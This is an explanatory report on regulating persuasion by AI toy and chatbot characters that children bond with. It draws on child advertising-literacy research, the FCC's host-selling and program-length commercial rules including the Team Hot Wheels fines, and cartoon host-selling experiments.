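# Limits on persuasion and agenda-steering by AI characters that children bond with

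## How children understand selling, bond with characters and meet AI that speaks first

An AI character is a figure with a name, a voice and a personality whose lines are written live by a language model. Some are AI toys, which are physical toys with a built-in chatbot that talks with a child. Others are companion chatbots, which are AI systems that give humanlike, adaptive replies and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. These characters mostly respond to the child, but they sometimes engage in proactive steering, which means raising a topic, recommending something, offering an opinion or making a request that the child didn't ask for.

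Since the 1970s, American broadcasting has dealt with advertisers who want to use children's affection for program characters. Federal rules therefore restrict host-selling, in which a program's character sells products during or next to the program, and program-length commercials, in which an ad for an associated product makes the whole show count as advertising. Whether similar limits should apply to AI characters depends partly on what children understand about selling and how they feel about characters. Psychologists have studied both for decades, mostly with television.

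### Telling an advertisement from a program

The usual account of how children come to understand advertising comes from the American Psychological Association's *Report of the APA Task Force on Advertising and Children* (Wilcox, Kunkel and colleagues, 2004). A child first has to tell the advertisement from the program around it, then recognize that it is meant to persuade her and discount it accordingly. Researchers call this second ability persuasion knowledge, which means that a person understands when a message is meant to influence them and can use that understanding.

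Children under about four or five do not reliably tell programs from commercials. Many explain a commercial as if it were a scene from the show. Announcements that a program will return after the commercials generally do not help, probably because they look and sound like the program and often feature its characters. This is a problem for what regulators call the separation principle, the requirement that children be able to tell where a program stops and advertising starts. At four or five, most children can tell programs from commercials, but they rely on surface differences, such as commercials being shorter or funnier.

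Children recognize the purpose later, at around seven or eight, because doing so requires taking someone else's point of view, which young children find hard. In a role-playing experiment with Sesame Street characters, preschoolers understood buying well before they understood selling. In another study, six-year-olds could not describe themselves favorably to improve their chances of getting onto a team, which suggests that they would also struggle to notice a company promoting itself.

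Even at eight, children's understanding of advertising is crude. A child may know that a commercial is meant to get her to buy the cereal without realizing that the advertiser's interests differ from hers, that the message is therefore slanted, and that she should listen to it differently. Wilcox and colleagues cite a 2002 study in which fewer than half of eight-year-olds understood the persuasive purpose of commercials. More exposure does not seem to speed up this understanding, since children who watch a lot of television, and so presumably see far more commercials, do no better than others their age.

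The ages are approximate and have always been disputed. In the early 1980s some researchers argued that young children know more than they can put into words. One team showed three- to six-year-olds a commercial and then a pair of pictures. In the first, a mother was shopping for cereal with her child at a supermarket, and in the second, a child was watching television. Asked which picture showed what the commercial was meant to get them to do, about 80% chose the supermarket. Several later teams failed to replicate this. More recent work has found a partial understanding of selling in some four-year-olds, but little sense of who is behind the advertisement.

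*Advertising and Young People's Critical Reasoning Abilities* (Packer, Croker and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 38 articles published since 2010. Children generally understood selling intent (the advertiser wants you to buy) better than persuasive intent (the advertiser is trying to change what you think of the product). In an Australian study that used a McDonald's television commercial, only 40% of eleven- and twelve-year-olds understood the persuasive intent. In a second study, 12% of ten- to twelve-year-olds and 1% of seven- to nine-year-olds did. The ages are similar enough that the gap between the studies probably reflects the questionnaires as much as the children, but neither result supports the idea that children understand persuasive intent by age eight.

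Packer and colleagues pooled nine experiments and found that advertising made children's attitudes to the brand or product more favorable by about 0.4 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.64), with large differences between studies. They concluded that a greater understanding of advertising gave no protection, but the measures of understanding differed too much to pool, and the individual results were mixed. One Belgian experiment found no relation between children's advertising literacy and their attitude to the brand. In another, children without persuasion knowledge came to like the brand more than children who had it, and an Australian study found that children with a better grasp of persuasive intent liked the advertised food less. Knowledge may therefore help some children some of the time, but a rule that relies on it to protect them has weak support.

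The finding most relevant to AI characters comes from four of the reviewed studies, in which children understood television commercials better than digital advertising, mostly advergames (games built around a brand). In one study, children who were more involved in the game were less likely to identify the commercial content. The same may be true of conversations with AI characters, which are at least as absorbing as a game and have no commercial breaks, but none of these experiments had a character selling in conversation.

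### Bonds with characters

Research on affection for characters goes back to 1956, when Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl described the imaginary interactions between hosts of television variety shows and their audiences at home. According to the encyclopedia entry *Attachment to Media Characters*, they said viewers had a "seeming face-to-face relationship" with the host. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026), a paper on personalized AI agents, credits Horton and Wohl's article with a distinction that researchers still use. A parasocial interaction happens during the program, while a parasocial relationship is a lasting, one-sided emotional bond with a media character or personality. In *Parasocial Interactions and Relationships*, Schramm explains that interaction through television is one-sided because the viewer's reactions cannot reach the performer.

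Young children bond with puppets and cartoons as well as with people. The Digital Wellness Lab's *Children & Artificial Intelligence*, a literature review, describes a survey in which parents of children aged six months to eight years answered questions about a favorite character. The answers fell into three groups. Attachment is the security and comfort a child takes from the character, much as she would from a trusted adult. Character personification means treating the character as a person with human qualities. Social realism is the belief that the character is real and could exist outside the screen. Later research added humanlike needs, the belief that the character can get hungry or sleepy.

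These components matter for steering in different ways. A child who takes comfort from a character has a reason to trust its recommendations. A child who thinks a character gets sleepy may well think it also gets lonely, and so may find it hard to leave when the character asks them to stay. The survey alone doesn't establish either effect, because it measured what parents believed about their children's feelings and didn't test how children respond to a character's requests.

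The same survey linked stronger bonds to encouragement from parents, repeated exposure, interaction with the character during viewing, and play with toys of the character. With television, the program provides the exposure, and the toy is bought separately later. An AI toy combines the exposure, the interaction and the plaything in one object.

### When the character answers

Television characters could pretend to listen by asking a question, pausing, and praising whatever the child had shouted at the screen. But they lacked social contingency, meaning they could not respond to what a particular child had just said or done. *How Do Fans Use AI Social Chatbots?* makes the broader point that celebrities and fictional characters mostly had no way to address one audience member individually, and that character chatbots provide one.

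Whether "parasocial" still fits is debatable. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* keeps the word but cites Liu's 2025 review of the field, which cautions that modern chatbots are more reciprocal and adaptive than anything Horton and Wohl had in mind. The word remains useful because the relationship is still partly one-sided. What a child says can now change the character's next line, but she still cannot see who operates the character, what that company wants from her or what information it keeps.

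People can form bonds with talking software. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 303 users of AI companions and then had 110 of them chat once a week with a generic chatbot. By the third week, their perceptions of the generic chatbot were converging on their perceptions of their own companions. That study concerned companion users in general rather than children, for whom the evidence comes mainly from voice assistants. *Parent Reports of Young Children's Parasocial Relationships with Conversational Agents* (Hoffman, Owen and Calvert, 2021) drew on parents' reports about 92 young children and found that the children developed close emotional ties with assistants such as Alexa and treated them as having feelings.

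Children's own answers are more mixed. The Digital Wellness Lab describes interviews with six- to ten-year-olds in which 65% said a digital assistant could be a friend and 83% said it was all right to sell one. In a smaller study of five- and six-year-olds who had a smart speaker at home for two to three weeks, 11 of 18 called it alive because it talked or sounded like a person. Children can evidently see an assistant as both a friend and an object, so teaching them that a character is a machine may not loosen the bond much.

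Talking machines were common in homes before today's chatbots. In a 2020 survey by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's media, 41% of homes had a smart speaker and 25% of children aged eight and under used one often or sometimes, mostly to play music or fool around with it. Those figures leave out companion chatbots and predate the current AI toys. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026), a review of 100 studies of young people and AI, describes young people as among the earliest and most frequent adopters of new technologies. It also found that countermeasures for most of the risks had only been proposed, and that researchers had tested very few.

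### How an AI character comes to speak first

A language model runs only when other software calls it, sending a block of text for the model to continue. When a character seems to speak unprompted, someone has set up the call, the text or the model's trained behavior to make that happen.

In an invented example, a toy dragon chimes at four in the afternoon and asks a seven-year-old how her loose tooth is doing. It says it knows a new story about the tooth fairy and asks whether she would like to hear it. Five different mechanisms could have produced that greeting.

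The first is the operator's instructions, which the company writes and the software places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. They might tell the model to play a cheerful dragon, ask about the child's day and offer one story per session. The detail about the tooth comes from stored memory. The software saved a short note about it after an earlier chat, and today it added that note to the text the model receives. Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back?* points out that AI toys can record, store and learn from a child's words. Not every product carries memories from one session to the next, however.

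A scheduler sets the hour at which the character speaks. A timer, or a rule such as "two days without a conversation", triggers a call to the model, and the result arrives as a phone notification or as speech from the toy. The tooth fairy story comes from a catalog of stories, games or products, whose descriptions the software searches for a match. If it matches only on what the child has said in the current session, and the item is for sale, this is contextual advertising. If it matches on a stored profile, the company is targeting that particular child. The idea is older than chatbots; Wilcox and colleagues describe a game on the Barbie website that asked a girl about her taste in clothes and activities and then offered a "suggestion" about which doll would make a good friend for her.

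The fifth mechanism is training, and it is the hardest to see. A company might score the model's replies by how long each conversation lasts, or whether the child comes back the next day, and then train the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. If children talk longer when the dragon ends on a question, the dragon will end on questions, even though nobody wrote an instruction to do so. A company can get a similar result without training by trying two versions of the instructions on different users and keeping whichever produces longer sessions. Brookings worries about toys designed to strengthen the relationship and keep the child engaged, for example by always being ready to answer and comfort.

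Inspectors enforcing these limits can read a character's instructions, saved notes, schedules and catalogs, but those documents won't show a habit the character learned in training. To find one, inspectors have to compare many conversations or learn what the company rewarded during training.

### Four aims of steering

The dragon's offer of a story could serve different purposes. If the story costs money or features a doll that the company makes, the aim is to sell. If the story is free, the company might be offering it to keep the child using the product longer. The company might also use the story to spread an opinion about religion, a politician or how girls ought to behave. Or it might want to benefit the child by helping her practice listening or stop worrying about her tooth.

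Nearly all research on persuasion knowledge concerns selling. A ten-year-old may have learned that commercials are meant to make her buy things. She is much less likely to have been taught to ask why a friendly voice is urging her to stay, and no product appears on screen to reveal the purpose. Attempts to shape her opinions are even harder to recognize, because children constantly pick up opinions from people they trust, and mostly should.

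Steering for the child's benefit has a precedent in the public service announcement, the short unpaid message about safety or health that runs in program breaks. Young children do not distinguish these from commercials, but Wilcox and colleagues saw no particular concern in that because the content is so benign. Their reasoning works for a fixed message that every parent can watch, but less well for advice that a model composes for one child, perhaps while she is alone in her bedroom. Still, a ban on everything unprompted would also block a good deal that parents want. For example, researchers have built a conversational version of Elinor, a character from American public television, that asks children unprompted science questions during the show.

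Commercial, engagement and educational aims overlap in practice. A single paid bedtime story can bring in revenue, lengthen the session and improve a child's vocabulary, and the wording of the offer may be identical whichever aim the company had in mind. A transcript is enough to enforce a rule against naming products, but enforcing a rule against prolonging use for its own sake requires evidence of what the company intended or rewarded, which the company holds.

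## Hot Wheels and the American rules on selling through children's programs

### The first complaint

In 1969 the ABC television network began showing *Hot Wheels*, a cartoon about young racing drivers that shared its name with Mattel's line of toy cars. Toy companies complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that licenses American broadcast stations, that the show was a thirty-minute commercial. One of them was Mattel's rival Topper Toys, according to the encyclopedia article *Hot Wheels (TV series)*.

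The FCC partly agreed. It let the cartoon stay on the air but ordered stations to log some of its running time as advertising. The FCC used these logs to see how much advertising a station carried when it came up for license renewal. Under the order, a story could count as advertising even while no commercial was running, an idea the FCC later largely dropped.

Action for Children's Television, a Boston group, wanted much more than a change to the logs. In February 1970 it asked the FCC to ban all commercials and sponsorship on children's programs, to stop performers from using or mentioning products by brand name, and to require at least 14 hours of children's programming a week. The ban on brand names would have applied even to unpaid mentions, and so went further than the rules the FCC eventually adopted.

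The FCC reported in *Petition of Action for Childrens Television (ACT) for Rulemaking* (1971) that more than 2,000 letters supported ACT and about 20 opposed it. Most opponents said parents should control what their children watch. Broadcasters argued that the proposals violated the First Amendment and that nobody could precisely define a children's program. They also warned that an advertising ban would cut off the programs' funding.

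The FCC responded by opening an inquiry without proposing a rule. It reasoned that children's ideas "are largely not yet crystallized and are therefore open to suggestion". That would justify concern about any kind of persuasion, but the FCC's questions to stations about persuasion were all about advertising. Commissioner Nicholas Johnson, who thought the agency was stalling, quoted the writer Joseph Seldin's remark that manipulating children's minds on religion or politics would set off "a parental storm of protest", whereas in commerce children were "fair game". Seldin was complaining about how little protected children from sellers, but his remark may also help explain why the American rules covered products and not opinions, since people expected parents to notice propaganda and object to it. That was reasonable to expect when children watched television in the living room, but it is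 less so when a child talks privately with an AI character.

### Expectations, then repeal

The inquiry led to a policy statement in 1974, which the FCC summarized in *Children's Television Obligations Of Digital Television Broadcasters* (2000). The FCC concluded that children are more "trusting and vulnerable to commercial 'pitches' than adults" and cannot distinguish conceptually between programs and advertising. It expected broadcasters to separate the two, to end host-selling and product tie-ins (plugs inside the program), and to honor the industry's voluntary limits of 12 minutes of advertising an hour on weekdays and 9.5 on weekends.

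Stations separate programs from commercials with "bumpers", announcements of at least five seconds such as "and now a word from our sponsor". According to Wilcox and colleagues, bumpers are generally of little help to young children.

The restriction on host-selling covers human presenters as well as characters. It applies even when the product has nothing to do with the show, so a cartoon bear may not advertise breakfast cereal during his own program, though he may during someone else's. The reasoning is that a child who has just spent half an hour with the bear will trust him, an idea researchers have since tested in experiments.

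The FCC had a looser test for program-length commercials in 1974. According to *Program-Length Commercials*, a page of University of Oregon course notes, the test was whether the program was interwoven with the sponsor's advertising and in essence auxiliary to it. Applying it required looking at the content of the show, as the FCC had done with *Hot Wheels*.

The 1974 statement set out expectations but no binding limits. Action for Children's Television challenged it in court and lost in 1977. Two years later, after finding that the industry had not responded to its call for better children's programs, the FCC proposed requiring five hours of programs a week for preschoolers and two and a half for school-age children. In 1984 it dropped the proposal and left the supply of programs to the market. In a separate order that year, it repealed the commercial guidelines for children's programs.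 Educational programming on commercial stations then fell markedly, and advertising in children's shows increased.

Cartoons tied to toys and games were already on the air before the repeal. Currence (1983) reported that Action for Children's Television had complained to the FCC about ABC's *Pac-Man*, CBS's *Dungeons and Dragons* and NBC's *Smurfs*. Peggy Charren, the group's president, said the shows mixed editorial and advertising language so completely that it was impossible to tell them apart. Rostron (1996) wrote in the law review article *Return to Hot Wheels* that such programs multiplied during the 1980s as the FCC deregulated children's television.

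In 1987 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for Action for Children's Television, which had challenged the repeal. The court held that the FCC had not adequately explained why it was dropping the limits on advertising to children, and sent the matter back to the agency. The ruling did not itself restore the limits or outlaw toy-based cartoons.

The FCC opened a review that October, but its general counsel, Diane Killory, sounded unconvinced that much needed fixing. In the Los Angeles Times' *FCC Will Review Kidvid Ad Policy*, she said that a toy behind a show did not in itself indicate a problem, and that the agency had no evidence that its existing policies harmed children. She added that any regulation of content raised First Amendment concerns. The review did not cover whether toymakers that produce cartoons must identify themselves as sponsors, a question that had reached the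 courts separately over a broadcast of *He-Man* in Los Angeles.

### The 1990 Act and the 1991 definition

The *Children's Television Act of 1990* became law that October. It limits commercial stations and cable operators to 10.5 minutes of advertising an hour in children's programs on weekends and 12 on weekdays. The weekday limit matched the old voluntary guideline, while the weekend limit allowed one more minute an hour. The Senate report on the Act also reaffirmed the FCC's policies on separation, host-selling and tie-ins.

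When a station applies to renew its license, the FCC must consider whether it kept to the time limits and whether it served children's educational needs. Under a 1996 FCC guideline, a station could meet the educational requirement by airing three hours a week of programs designed to teach. The same law restricts selling to children and pushes broadcasters to influence them for their own good, but it largely lets broadcasters choose the lessons.

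The rules the FCC adopted under the Act in April 1991 apply to programs originally produced for children aged 12 and under. They call advertising "commercial matter" and define it as "air time sold for purposes of selling a product", so material counts only if the advertiser gave the broadcaster something of value, directly or indirectly, for airing it. A presenter's praise for a toy does not count if she praises it simply because she likes it.

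The FCC also redefined program-length commercials. Under the new definition, a show linked to a product became one if the station ran that product's commercials during the show. The University of Oregon notes describe another case, in which a program advertises a product within the show itself, without the usual separation between program and advertising. Of the situations the rules cover, this is the most similar to an AI character recommending something in mid-conversation.

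The main definition depends on where a commercial runs. If a station shows a *G.I. Joe* cartoon with a commercial for a G.I. Joe figure in the break, the whole half hour counts as advertising. Moving the commercial to an unrelated program later in the day makes the cartoon ordinary children's programming, even if the toymaker produced it and designed each episode around a new figure.

Charren had objected to this approach before the FCC adopted the rules. She told Education Week (1990) that the law already barred G.I. Joe commercials during the toy's own show, and added, "They just defined the problem differently." Andrew Schwartzman of the Media Access Project, another advocacy group, told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that his side had wanted the definition to take account of merchandising plans. Charren thought the FCC had done what Congress expected, though it could have gone further.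 On the other side, Richard Kaplar of the Media Institute predicted "a great constitutional test" for the regulations.

### Rostron's criticism and the FCC's reasons

Rostron's article is the fullest criticism of the 1991 definition. Congress had told the FCC to deal with cartoons that were themselves advertisements, and the FCC responded with a rule about when commercials could air. A toy-based program falls outside the definition as long as the toy's commercial airs at another time. Rostron argues that the FCC "actually avoided facing" the problem and was wrong to present the new policy as consistent with its rulings of the 1960s and 1970s.

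The history supports him on that last point. In 1969 the FCC counted part of *Hot Wheels* as advertising. Under the main 1991 definition, the same cartoon would probably not have counted as advertising at all, as long as ABC ran Mattel's car commercials during other shows.

*Return to Hot Wheels* reports that the FCC rejected stricter proposals because they raised First Amendment issues or threatened excellent shows such as *Sesame Street*. A rule against toy-based cartoons would raise First Amendment concerns because a federal agency would have to judge whether a story is good enough, or independent enough of the toy, to count as a story. A rule about the placement of commercials avoids this by leaving producers free to make any program they like.

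The worry about *Sesame Street* was that a rule against programs with associated merchandise would catch it along with *He-Man*, because it had its own very successful line of toys and educational products. Charren answered that licensing characters from an established program differs from building a program around a toy. That distinction works for *Sesame Street*, whose characters were popular before most of the toys existed. It is harder to apply when a company develops the toy and the show together, and it requires the regulator to find out what the company was planning.

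The FCC also defended its definition by noting that young children already have trouble telling programs from unrelated commercials, and that a commercial for the show's own toy makes the boundary even harder to see. This argument supports a ban on Hot Wheels commercials during a Hot Wheels show. It doesn't answer the complaint that the show is itself an advertisement, because the show can make a child want the car even if the child knows where the program ends.

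Rostron proposed that the FCC let broadcasters air what they liked and judge them at license renewal. It would review a station's overall record, including the program producer's intent, the placement and quantity of commercials, and any barter or profit-sharing deals between advertisers and producers. It could consult experts in children's needs and in television. He argued that this approach would be flexible enough to cover toy-based shows and narrow enough to survive a First Amendment challenge.

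The proposal would cover the cartoons that the 1991 definition misses, but a station would learn whether a program was acceptable only when its license came up for renewal, possibly years after the broadcast. The decision would depend on disputed evidence about other companies' intentions. By contrast, anyone with a recording can apply the FCC's main test in half an hour. Rostron is right that this test does not address the original complaint about *Hot Wheels*, but his alternative would have been considerably harder to enforce.

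### Characters on websites

By the early 2000s, children's programs were sending viewers to websites where the same characters could sell things all day. The FCC responded in 2004 by restricting which web addresses a station may show. The FCC's *Commercial limits in children's programs* (2017), the codified text, allows a station to display an address during a children's program, outside the time it counts as commercial, only if the website passes four tests. The site must offer a substantial amount of genuine program-related or other noncommercial content, and its main purpose must not be commercial. Its menu pages must clearly label which sections are commercial. The page the address leads to must not be used for selling or advertising.

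A further restriction applied the host-selling rule to websites. The 2004 version barred stations from showing the address of a website that used the program's characters to sell. After industry representatives and children's advocates jointly proposed changes, the FCC (2006) narrowed the restriction, which now covers only pages devoted mainly to free, noncommercial material about the program or one of its characters. A station may not show the site's address during or next to the program if those pages sell products featuring a character from it, or use such a character to "actively sell" anything.

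The FCC also exempted certain third-party websites, and the restriction does not cover pages devoted to many characters from several programs. In practice, a cartoon bear may not urge children to buy a plush toy of himself on the page where they play his free games, but he can appear in a separate shop on the same site.

This rule is sensible within its limits, because it keeps the character from selling where the child came to play. But it applies only because a broadcaster or cable operator put the website's address on the screen. The FCC was regulating the program that sends the child to the site, so a website that children find by themselves is outside these rules.

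### Team Hot Wheels

Almost fifty years after Topper's complaint, the FCC considered another case involving Hot Wheels. Sinclair Broadcast Group, which owns local television stations across the United States, was distributing a block of children's shows called KidsClick to its own stations and others. Between November 10 and December 16, 2018, a commercial for a toy called the Hot Wheels Super Ultimate Garage ran eleven times during eight half-hour episodes of one of those shows, *Team Hot Wheels*.

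*In the Matter of Cunningham Broadcasting Corporation* (2022), the FCC's notice of proposed fines, describes the case. Nobody disputed that the show was associated with the product or that the commercial had aired during it, so each of the eight episodes counted as a program-length commercial. Three episodes contained the commercial twice, but each was still counted only once.

A single commercial had such a large effect because of the time limits. On weekends, a station may air up to 10.5 minutes of advertising an hour. Once the garage commercial appears, the FCC counts all 30 minutes of the show as advertising, which puts the station at least 19.5 minutes over the limit. *Children's Programming Commercial Limits Violations Result in $3M Fine for Broadcasters*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, explains that this happens even if the actual commercials add up to less than the limit.

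The FCC has applied the definition to much smaller slips. Broadcast Law Blog's *program length commercial* describes 2010 cases in which the agency proposed fines of $25,000 to $70,000 per station for various breaches of the children's rules. In one, a Game Boy commercial during a *Pokémon* program showed a game card with the letters "MON" for one second. The largest fine was mostly for memorabilia website commercials that ran during *Yu-Gi-Oh!* and referred very briefly to Yu-Gi-Oh trading cards.

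One second of a card probably did not confuse many children about what they were watching. The rule is therefore very strict about fleeting images inside a show but allows a half-hour story about the toy, which is roughly the reverse of the early complainants' concerns. The rule is clear, however, and a station can always comply by checking its commercials against its programs.

Many stations told the FCC that the garage commercials had aired by mistake. Some stations owned by other companies pointed out that the commercials came embedded in programming from Sinclair. The FCC accepted neither excuse. Under the statute, a violation is "willful" if the station meant to do the act, even if it didn't mean to break the law, and a station cannot transfer its legal responsibility to a supplier. Even a station that had no technical means of removing the commercials was as liable as Sinclair.

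The violations came to light largely because stations must certify that they complied with the commercial limits when they renew their licenses. From June 2020 several stations answered "No," and that November Sinclair gave the FCC a fuller account covering 85 stations. The FCC first proposed a $20,000 fine against a Baltimore station with a different owner that had carried the same episodes. In September 2022 it proposed fines for more than 100 stations. Sinclair's share was $2,652,000 for 83 stations, which works out to $4,000 for each of 663 affected showings.

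The FCC confirmed the fines on September 6, 2024. A month later, Sinclair and the other license holders asked the FCC to cancel the fines in full. Sinclair's part of the case ended on June 27, 2025, with a settlement, which the FCC published in *Sinclair Broadcast Group, LLC, Applications for Renewal of License and Pending Matters* (2025). Sinclair agreed to pay $500,000 and to adopt a plan for complying with the rules, and the FCC renewed its licenses.

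The payment was less than a fifth of the original fines, and it also settled unrelated matters such as late paperwork and a captioning problem. The settlement included only one station that Sinclair did not own, in Omaha, and the FCC said it would deal with the others separately.

The case took more than six years, even though the facts were simple and Sinclair had reported itself. The FCC never had to decide whether *Team Hot Wheels* was an advertisement for toy cars, which had been the question in 1969. If the garage commercial had run during another company's cartoon, the same eight episodes would not have broken any limit under the main definition.

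The rules have stayed in force since the settlement. The eCFR's *Television Broadcast Stations* still included the section containing the time limits in August 2026, and according to Broadcast Law Blog's *Children's Programming and Advertising*, stations still had to certify their compliance that January. The FCC (2026) opened an inquiry into children's television in April, but it concerned the ratings that tell parents which programs are suitable, not advertising.

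## Experiments on cartoon characters that advertise during their own shows

Regulators have two possible reasons to stop Fred Flintstone from selling cereal during *The Flintstones*. Young children may not notice that the story has stopped and the selling has begun (confusion), or they may notice but want the cereal more because Fred is offering it (appeal). American regulators have relied on both reasons. The argument that a child will trust a character after watching him for half an hour is about appeal. But Shanahan and Hyman describe rulings on program-length commercials, including one on *The Flintstones* and Fruity Pebbles cereal, as based on the worry that children could not tell characters from sellers.

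Confusion and appeal call for different rules. A station can reduce confusion by moving the commercial to another show or announcing it more clearly. Neither step does much about appeal, since children like Fred just as much outside his own show.

For most of the 1970s, researchers had little reason to test either idea. The code of the National Association of Broadcasters, the stations' trade group, prohibited host-selling until an antitrust lawsuit forced the group to drop the code. Some independent stations then began running host-selling commercials. Kunkel tested their effects in a doctoral dissertation, *Children's understanding of television advertising* (1984), and later published the results as *Children and Host-Selling Television Commercials* (1988).

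### Mistaking the commercial for the show

In an earlier experiment, from 1975, Atkin showed children aged three to seven a Fruity Pebbles commercial starring the Flintstones. As Kunkel describes it, one group saw the commercial during a Flintstones cartoon. A second group watched the cartoon and then saw the commercial during a different program. A control group saw only that program, with the commercial in it. The characters ate cereal only in the commercial, so Atkin asked the children whether they remembered the characters eating cereal and where it had happened.

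Among the children who remembered the cereal, a quarter of those who had seen the commercial inside the cartoon thought it was part of the program. The other groups did no better, and the children who saw the commercial after the cartoon did slightly worse, so this result doesn't show that host-selling caused the confusion.

Kunkel had good reasons to doubt this result. Fewer children in the two Flintstones groups remembered the cereal, and Atkin excluded those who forgot it from the further questions, which may have left out some of the most confused children. Atkin also analyzed three-year-olds together with seven-year-olds, whose answers could have hidden a problem among the youngest.

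Kunkel's own experiment had 152 children from seven schools and day care centers around Los Angeles, 72 of them aged four or five and 80 aged seven or eight. Each child watched an 11-minute cartoon, either *The Flintstones* or *The Smurfs*, followed by the network's usual five-second separator and a 30-second cereal commercial. In the host-selling version, the Flintstones advertised Fruity Pebbles after their own cartoon and the Smurfs advertised Smurfberry Crunch after theirs. In the comparison version, Kunkel swapped the two commercials, so every child saw cartoon characters selling cereal and only the match between show and commercial varied.

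An interviewer then gave the child five photographs, four from the cartoon and one from the commercial, and asked her to retell the story using some or all of them. A child who put the commercial into the story counted as confused, unless she made clear that she knew it was separate. Next the interviewer held up the photograph from the commercial and asked directly whether it was part of the show, a commercial or something else. Finally, the interviewer asked questions about the cereal.

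| Measure | Ages 4–5, different characters' show | Ages 4–5, characters' own show | Ages 7–8, different characters' show | Ages 7–8, characters' own show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the commercial out of the story | 31% | 24% | 64% | 42% |
| Called it a commercial when asked | 91% | 76% | 97% | 85% |
| Liking for the cereal (1 to 5) | 4.94 | 4.57 | 4.23 | 4.61 |
| Willingness to ask their mother for it (1 to 4) | 3.82 | 3.68 | 3.18 | 3.66 |
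| Picked the advertised cereal from three brands | 53% | 58% | 69% | 76% |

Host-selling made the commercial harder to recognize on both measures and at both ages. Kunkel had expected this effect only in the younger children. The evidence from the direct question is stronger than the evidence from the story task. An ordinary chi-square test on his story-task percentages and group sizes suggests that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 8% of the time, rather than the 2% he reports.

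Later accounts have tended to omit the older children's difficulty. *Children and Advertising*, an encyclopedia entry, cites Kunkel's article for the point that host-selling makes it particularly difficult for young children to tell ads from programs. But in his study, host-selling reduced the performance of seven- and eight-year-olds about as much as that of the younger group on the direct question, and more on the story task.

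Among the four- and five-year-olds, 83% could label the commercial when asked, but only about 28% kept it out of the story. Many who labeled it correctly explained that "they told you about cereal". These children may have learned that talk about products is called a commercial without understanding that it is separate from the story.

Host-selling had no detectable effect on whether children understood the commercial's purpose. Kunkel used a harder version of the supermarket picture test, which added a third photograph, of a child eating the cereal at home. Only 24% of the younger children and 30% of the older ones first chose the picture of a mother and child buying the cereal, while most chose the eating picture. When he asked what the cartoon wanted them to do, the younger children were somewhat more likely to pick buying or eating cereal if they had seen the host-selling version, but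 the difference was small and he treated the question as exploratory.

Wilson and Weiss (1992), in *Developmental differences in children's reactions to a toy advertisement*, studied the toy-based cartoons that Action for Children's Television had complained about, rather than cereal. They showed a toy advertisement to girls aged four to six, seven to eight and nine to eleven. The advertisement appeared next to a cartoon based on the toy, separated from that cartoon, or with an unrelated cartoon. The youngest girls were worse at recognizing the advertisement and understanding its intent when they had also seen the toy's cartoon. The older girls showed no such difference.

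This result contradicts Kunkel's for seven- and eight-year-olds. Differences in the product, the cartoons or how each team measured recognition could explain the discrepancy, as could the absence of boys, but the two experiments don't show which of these matters. In both experiments, children under about six or seven had trouble recognizing the advertising.

Separating the advertisement from the toy's cartoon didn't solve the problem for the youngest girls, yet the 1991 American definition of a program-length commercial depends on that separation. A gap of several hours might work better than the one in the experiment, but the finding doesn't support the idea that moving the commercial is enough.

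### Wanting the product more

The results of the three experiments differ more sharply on persuasion. In Atkin's experiment, children who saw the Fruity Pebbles commercial during *The Flintstones* wanted the cereal significantly more than a control group who saw it during a Bugs Bunny program. Wilson and Weiss expected a similar effect but found none at any age.

Kunkel found no overall effect on liking, requests or brand choice, but the results differed by age. The older children liked the cereal more, and were more willing to ask for it, when its characters had just appeared in the cartoon. He described the younger children's responses as virtually identical in both versions, although their liking fell by 0.37 points, about as much as the older children's rose (0.38).

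The result for requests is reasonably strong. The result for liking is weaker than the dissertation suggests, because the reported p-value is 0.01 but the test statistic corresponds to about 0.06. The younger children in the comparison group also rated the cereal 4.94 out of 5, so host-selling had almost no room to raise the score.

Similar commercials for the same kind of product swayed the three- to seven-year-olds in Atkin's study but not the four- and five-year-olds in Kunkel's. It is hard to base a rule about appeal on these conflicting results.

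When host-selling does persuade children, it does not seem to do so by confusing them. The youngest children in both later experiments had more trouble recognizing the advertisement but did not want the product more. *The Effects of Food Marketing on Children's Preferences* also reports little direct evidence that younger children are inherently easier to persuade through advertising in general.

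These comparisons may also understate characters' influence on children. The children in Kunkel's comparison group and Atkin's control group still watched a famous cartoon character praise a cereal. Because nobody saw the cereal advertised without the character, the experiments could measure only how much his own show added to the ad's effect, not how much he added himself.

Experiments on celebrity endorsement come closer to that. Kunkel describes one in which Ross and colleagues showed boys aged eight to fourteen a commercial for a model race car, with or without a famous racing driver. Including the driver increased the boys' preference for the toy at all ages. Four unpublished studies also found that celebrities improved children's feelings about a product, often more so when the children liked or identified with them more. Atkin, however, found that an astronaut sold cookies no better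 than an ordinary man did. But 40% of the children in that study gave astronauts the lowest possible rating, so it was a poor test of the effect of affection.

Kunkel's data also weakly suggest that a show can sell a product without a commercial for it, though the groups were small. Of 17 younger children who watched the Smurfs' cartoon followed by the Flintstones' commercial, eight chose the Smurfs' cereal and seven chose the Flintstones' cereal they had just seen advertised. After the Flintstones' cartoon and the Smurfs' commercial, only two of 17 chose the Flintstones' cereal. The difference may be because Smurfberry Crunch has the characters' name on it and Fruity Pebbles does not, or because the children liked the Smurfs better. These results support the original complaint about *Hot Wheels* more than they support a rule about commercial breaks.

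### Knowing it is an advertisement and wanting it anyway

Ross and colleagues found that recognizing an advertisement did not make older boys safe from its influence. The eleven- to fourteen-year-olds were more aware of the commercial's purpose than the younger boys and more skeptical of its claims, but the racing driver still made them want the toy more.

Kunkel's results suggest the same, though less directly. When asked, all but six of the 41 older children in the host-selling group called the commercial a commercial. Those six probably don't account for the group's greater willingness to request the cereal, so some children who recognized the advertisement were probably swayed too. But Kunkel did not report the two answers child by child, and more than half of the group seemed confused on the story task. He concluded that the cause of the older children's response was unclear.

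Repetition can weaken skepticism too. Rossiter and Robertson (1974) asked boys in first, third and fifth grade what they wanted for Christmas, once in early November and again just before the holiday. In November, the boys who best understood and distrusted commercials asked for fewer toys advertised on television. By late December, after weeks of toy commercials, they were as likely to ask for them as the other boys. The study didn't involve a host character, but it gives reason to doubt that teaching children to spot a sales pitch will protect them from one they hear every day.

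### What one cartoon and one commercial can show

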